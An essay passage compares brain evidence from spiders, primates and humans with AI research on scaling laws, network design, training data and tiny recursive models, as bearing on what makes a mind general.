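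Neuron number explains the ravens much better than brain size does, but it doesn't explain *Portia*, a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders. A *Portia* brain would fit on a pinhead, and researchers estimate that even much larger spiders have only tens of thousands of neurons. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which each spider could see two boxes from the top of a tower, one containing prey and the other pieces of leaf. To reach the prey without getting wet, the spider had to climb down, walk away from the box and find the start of the right walkway. The experimenters removed the prey and leaves once the spider had left the top of the tower, so it had to remember where to go. Of the 266 spiders that chose a walkway, 251 took the correct one.

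None of the spiders had seen the apparatus before or had any training, so they could not have learned the route by trial and error. This is impressive planning for such a small brain, but Cross and colleagues regard the ability as innate, and *Portia* uses similar detours when it hunts in the wild. A small brain with the right wiring can evidently solve a difficult problem, but the experiment didn't test whether it could learn to solve many unfamiliar ones.

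Willemet argues more broadly that brains from different groups are not scaled versions of one model. Monkeys and apes, for example, have on average about twice as much neocortex as carnivores with a brainstem region of the same size. We can therefore infer little about whether an elephant is cleverer than a person just from its larger brain. By the same reasoning, the elephant shows that a trend within one brain design can fail across designs, but it doesn't refute the evidence from primates.

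### Differences among people

Human brains all share roughly the same design, but their size is only weakly related to test scores. In a 2015 review of 88 studies, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that volume would predict about 6% of the variation in scores. The effect of extra tissue may be even smaller than this suggests, since good childhood nutrition could increase both brain volume and IQ. But brain size varies much less among healthy adults than between monkeys and apes, so a weak effect among people is compatible with a strong one across species.

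Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's cerebrum to treat severe epilepsy. In 2019, Dorit Kliemann and colleagues scanned six adults who had lost a hemisphere in childhood. All six had good language skills, and the networks in their remaining hemisphere were organised much as they are in other people, but were more strongly connected to one another. These six were unusually successful patients. Many others score well below average on intelligence tests, often because of the disease that required the operation.

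People left with half a cortex after surgery have about 8 billion cortical neurons. A gorilla would have between 6 and 7 billion if its cortex holds about a fifth of its neurons, as is usual in primates. The difference seems far too small to explain why these patients can hold a conversation and a gorilla can't. Something about how a human brain develops, or what it learns, must matter a great deal. The comparison isn't exact, because the patients keep their whole cerebellum and some had begun to speak before surgery.

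The extinct human relative *Homo floresiensis* raises similar doubts about the importance of brain size. It lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until at least 60,000 years ago and had a brain of roughly 400 cubic centimetres, about the size of a chimpanzee's and less than a third of the modern human average. If its brain followed the primate rule, it had about 28 billion neurons. Archaeologists have found stone tools in the same layers as its bones. Its discoverers also thought it used fire, but later work dated the evidence of fire in the cave to about 41,000 years ago, when modern humans had probably arrived.

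*Homo naledi* lived in southern Africa around 300,000 years ago with a brain of 465 to 610 cubic centimetres. In 2023 Lee Berger and colleagues claimed that it buried its dead deep in a cave and carved marks on the walls. Other archaeologists objected that the bones could have got there without burial and that nobody had dated the carvings. If the claims are right, a brain less than half the size of ours was enough for behaviour that most archaeologists had credited only to people with much larger brains.

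Casts of the inside of *naledi* skulls suggest that parts of the frontal lobe had a humanlike shape, so organisation could have made up for some of the missing volume. But a cast records only the brain's surface, and the behaviour this organisation would help explain is still in doubt. The tools from Flores are better evidence, though they show a skill rather than the range of things *floresiensis* could learn.

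### Looking for g in animals

If brains differ in some general ability, animals that score well on one test should tend to score well on unrelated tests, as people do. Researchers have looked for this pattern among members of one species and among the averages of different species. They call the common factor within a species *g*, as in humans, and the one across species *G*.

Cross and colleagues cite an experiment on 56 mice in which one factor accounted for 38% of the variation across five learning tasks, close to the usual human figure. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave 11 tasks to 22 cotton-top tamarins, which are small South American monkeys. The tasks included reaching around a transparent barrier and telling numbers apart. Every task correlated positively with a common factor, but the correlations ranged only from 0.25 to 0.54,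 so the factor accounted for between 6% and 29% of the variation in each task.

Other searches for a common factor have failed. Van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasant chicks in identical conditions and gave 31 of them nine tasks, such as learning which colour marked a mealworm and pecking through paper to reach one. They found no reliable common factor across the nine tasks. But when they analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks, 14 sets produced a factor that explained 28% to 35% of the variation. Researchers who had used only one of those 14 sets could have reported general intelligence in pheasants.

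The choice of tests can also inflate a result. Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012), in *A Modular Mind?*, point out that experimenters often describe the tasks they give mice as diverse, although nearly all are spatial. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between animals' scores on different tasks and found an average of 0.185, which is positive but much weaker than the correlations among people's test scores. Some of the difference may come from noisy measurement, since it is hard to motivate a monkey to do its best.

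Evidence for *G*, the factor across species, looks stronger at first. Fernandes, Woodley and te Nijenhuis (2014), in *Differences in cognitive abilities among primates are concentrated on G*, consider it clear that a general factor is not unique to humans. Simon Reader and colleagues analysed 62 primate species and found that one factor explained more than 65% of the variation in behaviours such as tool use, deception and learning from others. But both Reader's and Deaner's teams combined results from many published studies that used different methods on different species.

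Amici and colleagues avoided some of this by analysing individual results from 99 animals of seven species: chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans, gorillas, spider monkeys, capuchins and long-tailed macaques. The animals took up to 17 simple tasks covering self-control, memory, tracking hidden food as cups changed places, and choosing the cloth or string that would bring food within reach. The results divided as follows:

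| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Some species did better across all the tasks | 17% |
| Some species did better in particular kinds of task | 17% |
| Unexplained | 66% |

Spider monkeys did best with the cloths and strings, and orangutans did best at self-control. The great apes did not beat the monkeys overall. A single factor was therefore not enough to explain the results, though the results did not rule out general differences. Amici and colleagues acknowledge that different people tested different species, which could have produced some of the apparent specialisation. When they reanalysed only the three monkey species, which the same person had tested, the share for particular kinds of task was still 13%.

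They describe Deaner and colleagues' 85% as variance explained, which makes the contrast with their own 17% look very large. But the 85% is the proportion of rankings predicted correctly, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

### Why a factor would not make an animal general

Even a very strong *G* would not show that any animal has general intelligence. *G* describes only differences within the group tested, as Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out about *g*, so a group of spider species that do little except hunt could still have a *G*.

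The tests are also limited to simple problems, because an experimenter who wants to compare lemurs with gorillas has to use problems that both can attempt, usually with food as the reward. They may show that gorillas are better at many of these problems, but they leave out most of what makes people seem so much more general than gorillas, such as algebra, navigation by the stars and legal argument.

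A general factor would not settle whether a mind is one general mechanism or a collection of specialised ones. Banerjee and colleagues argue that some property of the whole brain, such as the condition of its neurons, could improve many separate mechanisms at once. Similarly, factories full of specialised machines would show a general factor if some factories had better electricity than others. On their account, the quantity and quality of brain tissue would matter even if no single part of the brain were responsible for general thought.

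### Learning from other people

In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues tested a third explanation, that humans are especially good at learning from one another. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Some tests were about the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, judging which of two amounts was larger or choosing a tool that would work. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze, understanding a pointing finger or copying a demonstration.

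| | Physical tests, correct | Social tests, correct |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 68% | 74% |
| Chimpanzees | 68% | About a third |
| Orangutans | 59% | About a third |

A child of that age already has a brain more than twice the size of a chimpanzee's, but the children were no better at the physical problems. In one of the social tests, they and the apes watched someone open a plastic tube with food inside. Many children copied the method, while the apes tended to bite the tube or try to break it. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have social skills that appear early and let them learn what the group they grow up in knows, not simply more general intelligence than apes.

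The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected that the comparison was unfair because the children were learning from a member of their own species, often with a parent nearby, while the captive apes had to interpret the gestures of a different species. This could explain part of the gap on the social tests, but hardly the equal scores on the physical tests. Many of the chimpanzees were also adults, while the children were toddlers, so the result shows only that a large brain gives a child little advantage at an early age.

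*The lemur baseline* reports that three lemur species, whose brains are small for primates, did worse than monkeys and apes on the physical part of the same battery but about as well on the social part. Among nonhuman primates, physical scores therefore seem to follow brain size more closely than social scores do, and the human advantage in social learning is not part of a general primate trend.

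The dispute about whether culture alone can explain human generality was partly about animals. cfoster0 argued in a comment on Ruthenis's post that many species have the necessary learning abilities and lack only language. Herrmann's results partly support this, since apes reasoned about objects as well as small children did. But the apes were worse at copying what a person did with a tube, which requires no language, so they lacked more than words. Experiments in which people raised chimpanzees at home also suggest this. Washoe, the most famous of these chimpanzees, learned about 130 signs from the psychologists Allen and Beatrix Gardner, but contact with human culture did not enable her to learn most of what a human child learns.

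Culture's contribution is easiest to see when people lose access to it. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills starved at Cooper Creek in central Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. Both groups ate a plant called nardoo, but Burke and Wills apparently didn't use the local preparation method, which makes it safer and more nourishing. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in. The explorers and the Yandruwandha had the same kind of brain but differed in what others had taught them.

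### The same brain with more to learn

*Homo sapiens* had brains of about the modern size 300,000 years ago, and skulls reached their present shape between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Brain size and neuron number therefore cannot explain the long delay before civilisation that Ruthenis and Deutsch discuss. Wiring could have changed later without leaving a trace in skulls, but the change would have had to reach populations on different continents that took up farming independently, so the build-up of knowledge is a simpler explanation.

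The brain evidence suggests several causes for why only humans built up so much knowledge. Brain size helps to predict which primates will do better on a range of tests, mainly because a larger primate brain has more neurons. Neuron counts also explain why a raven can rival an ape, and counts in the cortex help explain why elephants don't outperform humans despite having larger brains. But a person with half a cortex can use language and a gorilla cannot, so some of the difference must come from wiring and the way the brain develops. The jumping spider *Portia* shows how well a brain with very few neurons can solve one kind of problem when it is wired for it.

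How much of human generality we credit to the brain depends on whether generality means what people can already do or what they could learn. A child born 50,000 years ago could presumably have learned algebra at a modern school. If we count only existing skills, the adults of that time were much narrower than people today, and most of the difference is cultural. If we also count everything they could have learned, they were about as general as we are, and their generality has to be explained by the brain that made such learning possible.

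## Neural networks: what size bought and what design bought

Brains that differ in size nearly always differ in wiring too, so biologists can rarely tell what size alone contributes. AI researchers can separate the two more cleanly by training one neural network design at many sizes on the same text, or many designs at similar sizes, and several groups have done so.

### The case for scale

The best-known argument for scale is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton wrote that over 70 years of AI research, "general methods that leverage computation" had worked best by a large margin. Computation keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it eventually overtake methods built on what researchers know about a problem. The essay is an argument about methods, though people often cite it in support of bigger networks, and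 extra computation does little for a method that can't use it well.

A year later, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured what size was worth. They trained transformers with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the next token of text from web pages, and tested them on pages they had not seen. The measure was the loss, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the token that actually comes next. With plenty of data and training time, the loss depended on the number of parameters, *N*, as follows:

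L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

Doubling *N* multiplies the loss by 2^(−0.076), or 0.95, a drop of about 5%. For 1.5 billion parameters the formula gives a loss of 2.30, so the model typically assigns the correct token a probability of about 10%. With 3 billion parameters the loss is 2.19 and the probability is about 11%. Halving the loss would take roughly 9,000 times as many parameters.

These gains were small for the money but regular enough for a company to estimate what a larger model would achieve before paying for it. Loss followed similar laws as data and computation increased. The shape of the network hardly mattered. A wide transformer with six layers came within 3% of the loss of a narrower one with 48.

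The trend can't continue forever, because nobody can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore adds a floor that the loss never falls below, and treats the law as a fit to a particular range of experiments, not a universal theorem. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) notes that researchers usually measure these laws with the architecture and training data held fixed, so a scaling law describes what size adds to a given design, and another design may have a different law.

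### From prediction to many tasks

A model's loss can fall without the model becoming more general, because loss is an average over a huge number of tokens. A model can reduce it by learning to spell rare surnames or by learning arithmetic. Loss is therefore only an indirect sign of breadth, like the training computation that the EU counts. Still, Kaplan and colleagues found that models trained only on web pages improved at predicting books and Wikipedia almost in parallel with their improvement on web pages. That suggests the models were learning more than the patterns of one source, though the comparison covered only text prediction.

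GPT-3 provided better evidence. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters on every token (Brown, Mann and colleagues, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). The researchers gave it tasks entirely in text. For example, a user could write three English words with their French translations and then a fourth English word, and the model would try to supply the French without any change to its parameters. Larger models made much better use of such examples than smaller ones, and GPT-3 sometimes rivalled systems trained specially for one task.

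This is a gain in generality as well as capability, because one network could take on many tasks without being trained for each one. But GPT-3 still struggled on some tests, and its training text may have contained the answers to others. It also retained nothing from the examples once they were no longer in its input.

### The same loss, different abilities

Kaplan and colleagues' finding that shape hardly matters applies only to transformers. They also trained LSTMs on the same text. LSTMs are an older recurrent design that relies on a running summary of the preceding text. They predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as transformers did but fell behind on later ones, presumably because the summary had to hold more by then.

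Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, made a broader comparison. They trained more than 100 networks of ten designs, with 15 million to 40 billion parameters, on the same English text, then trained each further on language tasks and tested it. The plain transformer improved the most reliably with size, though it wasn't the best design at every size. On one set of tests, the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search, scored slightly higher than the plain transformer at the smallest size (57.1 to 56.9) but lower at the largest (78.3 to 81.5). Performer, which saves computation by approximating the transformer's attention calculation, improved much less with size.

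Their results also show that loss can be a poor measure of ability. The table compares a medium-sized transformer with the largest version of a design based on convolutions, which combine each token with its neighbours.

| | Parameters | Loss on text | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 223 million | 1.75 | 83.8 | 74.0 | 86.3 |
| Lightweight convolution | 2.3 billion | 1.75 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 72.9 |

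The two networks predicted text equally well, as measured by loss. But the convolutional one, despite having ten times as many parameters, did much worse on GLUE and SuperGLUE, which are collections of language tests, and on SQuAD, which tests question answering about a passage. Tay and colleagues suggest that tests like these require a network to relate one piece of text to another, which convolutions do badly.

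### An advantage that grows with size

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, asked how much computation a better design saves. They trained LSTMs of up to about 20 million parameters and transformers of up to about 29 million, and compared how much computation each needed to reach the same loss. The values in the last two rows are extrapolated from the measured trends to much larger amounts of computation.

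| Point of comparison | Computation an LSTM needs, relative to a transformer |
|---|---|
| A fairly high loss | 7.9 times |
| A lower loss | 29 times |
| Training budgets of 2017 | About 77 times (extrapolated) |
| Training budgets of 2023 | About 352 times (extrapolated, for an early form of transformer) |

The transformer's advantage therefore depends on scale. By contrast, improvements to the transformer after 2017, such as new activation functions and ways of encoding word order, saved about the same proportion of computation at every size tested, and most saved less than half.

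A second change also mattered more at larger scales. Kaplan and colleagues had advised companies to use most of any extra computation for more parameters and relatively little for more text. Later researchers found that both should grow at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that correcting the advice reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 computing budgets. The correction changed only how companies divided computation between parameters and text, not the network's design or the total budget.

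When a design's advantage grows with scale, nobody can divide the credit between them in a unique way. Suppose a new design is worth ten times its budget at a small scale and 80 times at a scale 1,000 times larger. This table shows how much computation the old design would need to match each combination:

| | Budget of 1 | Budget of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old design | 1 | 1,000 |
| New design | 10 | 80,000 |

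A company that moves from the old design on the small budget to the new one on the large budget gains a factor of 80,000. If it changes the design first, design appears to contribute a factor of 10 and scale 8,000. If it increases the budget first, scale appears to contribute 1,000 and design 80. Both calculations are correct, so there is no single way to divide the gain between architecture and scale here, because most of the benefit of each depends on the other.

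The same problem affects claims about how fast AI methods improve. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large transformers with the same design. Their efficiency seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it doesn't grow when compared with ordinary transformers of the same size.

Their largest figures should be treated with caution because they extrapolate trends in small networks by many orders of magnitude. Researchers have also tuned transformers far more than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might have narrowed the gap. But the advantage had already grown from 7.9 to 29 within the range they tested. A promising design could look mediocre in a small experiment, so it is hard to rule out designs that nobody has tried at scale.

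### Better text and longer reasoning

Some gains that seem to come from better design come from better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest amount of computation they tested, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text was equivalent to using 12.0 times as much computation, while switching recipes was equivalent to using 3.7 times as much.

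The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, both transformers, so the comparison left out the design change that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable. Both groups found modest gains from later changes, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The factors for recipe and text can't simply be multiplied. Their product is 12.0 × 3.7 = 44, but Patel and Han's figure for changing both together is a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years.

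Experiments on small models may also exaggerate the value of carefully selected text, because small models have less capacity to spare for poor material. Many changes to the recipe were made to stop large training runs from breaking down or to let models handle longer passages, not to save computation, so their main benefit would not appear in a small experiment.

Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, patents and legal opinions, scored worse than models trained on an earlier collection of ordinary web pages. Patel and Han think this is because their tests use the kind of English found on the web. This matters for generality because a model trained on the Pile may have known about more subjects and still looked less efficient, since nobody tested it on patents or code.

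Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for gains that come largely from better text. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) likewise attributes past gains largely to better text, but reports signs that changes to network design were starting to contribute more, citing new designs from DeepSeek and Google.

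Companies have also changed how models learn. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) credits the jump in ARC-AGI-1 scores to a shift from massive pretraining (the initial training on text) to using more computation while the model answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that switching to reasoning models helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining computation.

But companies build reasoning models from pretrained networks, so these models didn't replace pretraining. According to *ARC Prize 2025*, that year's models reasoned reliably only in fields that their training text covered well and where their answers could be checked. If so, the new method worked partly because pretraining had already supplied the knowledge.

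### Seven million parameters

Two very small networks seemed to show that the right design could make scale unnecessary. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Guan Wang and colleagues presented a network with 27 million parameters and two connected modules, a slow one for planning and a fast one for details. They based the idea loosely on the brain and called the model a step towards "Turing-complete universal computation". It scored 41% on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, better than many large language models of the time.

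In ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, the foundation confirmed a score of 32% on hidden puzzles, which it called impressive for such a small network. On ARC-AGI-2 the model scored 2%, and Chollet and colleagues don't generally treat scores below 5% on that test as meaningful. ARC Prize then changed parts of the system one at a time:

| Change | Effect on the public ARC-AGI-1 score |
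|---|---|
| Replace the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | At most about 5 points lower |
| Let the model revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow up to eight passes instead of one | Roughly doubled |
| Train only on examples from the 400 test puzzles, leaving out 560 other puzzles | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Close to the full score |

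The brainlike hierarchy, which had attracted most of the attention, made little difference. Repeated revision helped a great deal, mainly during training. A model trained to revise its answers scored over 15 points higher even when it had only one pass at test time. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) also suggests that the gains came largely from repetition rather than hierarchy.

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) kept the repetition and dropped the hierarchy. The resulting Tiny Recursive Model is a single network with two layers. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. The table gives scores in per cent, with a large language model for comparison. "Attention" is the mechanism that lets a transformer draw on any part of its input.

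| Network | Parameters | Hard Sudoku | Large mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, without attention | 5 to 19 million | 87.4 | 0.0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0 | 0.0 | 15.8 | 1.3 |

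The second network beat one with nearly 100,000 times as many parameters on all four kinds of puzzle. Enlarging it by doubling its layers to four, while halving the repetitions, lowered its Sudoku score from 87.4% to 79.5%. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorised too much of the training set, which had only 1,000 Sudokus, but says no theory supports this. The result is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that adding parameters stops helping when the amount of text is fixed.

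The small network had few parameters but still needed a lot of computation. Training it for ARC took about three days on four powerful chips. It also attempted each puzzle in up to 1,000 altered versions, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and gave the most common answer. Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) tested a public copy in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* and found that it solved 40% of the puzzles with this voting and 29% with a single attempt. The repeated passes that give the model its name added little at test time, raising the score from 38.25% after one pass to about 40% after four.

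### Is a puzzle network general?

The table makes the Tiny Recursive Model look more versatile than it is, because each column describes a separately trained network. The one that solves Sudokus can't solve mazes. Even the best design varies by task, since removing attention improved the Sudoku score by almost 13 points but reduced the maze score to zero.

The networks are narrow within ARC as well. A person attempting one of these puzzles works out the rule from the examples. When the two recursive models produce an answer, they receive only one grid and an identification number for the puzzle, so they must already have learned in training which rule goes with that number. When Roye-Azar and colleagues supplied a blank or random number, the score fell from 40% to zero. The rules allow training on a test puzzle's examples because the answer stays hidden, but neither model can attempt a new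 puzzle without more training.

If generality means breadth, these networks are about as general as a chess program. The training procedure is broader, since it can produce a Sudoku solver or a maze solver from suitable examples. Chollet's distinction between a skill and the process that produced it applies here. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a purer example, CompressARC, which starts with a randomly initialized network of 76,000 parameters for each puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles.

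Repeated revision can also help large networks. The company Poetiq built software that has Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose, check and improve its answers, and the model's ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 31% to 54%, at about 38 times the cost per puzzle. Large models have since passed 95% on the test.

The small networks show that a good way of learning can replace an enormous number of parameters on one kind of puzzle. Nobody has shown the same for a broad range of tasks, which would probably be harder because storing facts, vocabulary and skills takes parameters. Seven million could hold very little of a chatbot's knowledge. A small network could perhaps look up facts when it needed them, but its generality would then also depend on the source of those facts.

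### Would more scale be enough?

By 2026 few people doubted that scaling helped. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, found little hard evidence that it would soon stop working. Yann LeCun nevertheless maintains that scaling language models alone won't produce human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, calls 2020 to 2025 the "age of scaling" and thinks the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". Some of these critics think the transformer can't represent the world properly, while others blame how companies train it.

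AI companies are mostly betting on more of the current kind of training. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, an essay published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's site in June 2026, says that companies train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks with checkable results and hope that general problem-solving skills will emerge. The essay estimates that models learn from examples during training about a millionth as efficiently as people do. Supporters reply that a company pays for training once and then uses the model in billions of sessions, so what matters is how well the model learns within a session. On Chollet's definition, how intelligent these systems are depends on whether the learner is the training process or the finished model.

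The essay doubts that this approach will work equally well everywhere. Models had been slow to improve at operating a computer, although it is easy to check whether a program has ordered the right item. The essay suggests that one reason is that a thousand copies of a model can practise on identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would block a thousand automated shoppers. Companies therefore have to build imitation websites, which takes a lot of work. The limit comes from training data rather than network design, and it may be temporary.

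**Continual learning.** People keep learning on the job, while a released model's parameters normally stay fixed. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, companies don't simply keep training a model because new training changes the same connections that store old knowledge and can suddenly wipe it out, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The brain seems to avoid this by storing new memories quickly in the hippocampus while the neocortex changes slowly.

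In 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem", and Sutskever agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the problem might be easier than it seemed, and the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. That hadn't obviously happened by September, when GPT-6 Astra still lost what it had learned once a session ended.

Scaling could make the problem less important without solving it. People often need six months to become useful in a new job, and a model that could keep six months of work in its context window might not need to change its parameters. The ARC-AGI-3 results give this idea some support, since better memory software greatly improved the same network's scores. But those games were short, and nobody has shown that the method works over six months of work.

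**World models.** LeCun's preferred alternative is a system that learns to predict the consequences of actions by observing the world. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026), a Chinese survey of this research, describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes between two points but did badly when it had to take detours, as if it had learned the directions without a usable map of the streets. The experiment shows how accurate prediction can hide poor understanding, though the result is weak evidence about models also trained on maps, pictures and video.

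The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complains in the same survey that "world model" has become a label for whatever current AI lacks, and that nobody knows what such a model must contain. The proposal also combines several changes, including learning from video instead of text and training the system to predict the results of actions. Either could be tried with a transformer, so success wouldn't by itself show that transformers were the obstacle.

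Sutton's views show why *The Bitter Lesson* shouldn't be read as a defence of language models. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, he says that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, a former student, have founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually from their own experience. They argue that the world is too complex for an agent of any size to learn in advance, so agents will always need to update their knowledge. Sutton considers catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with a modified version of the standard training algorithm. If he is right, an existing network design could keep learning after release without being any larger.
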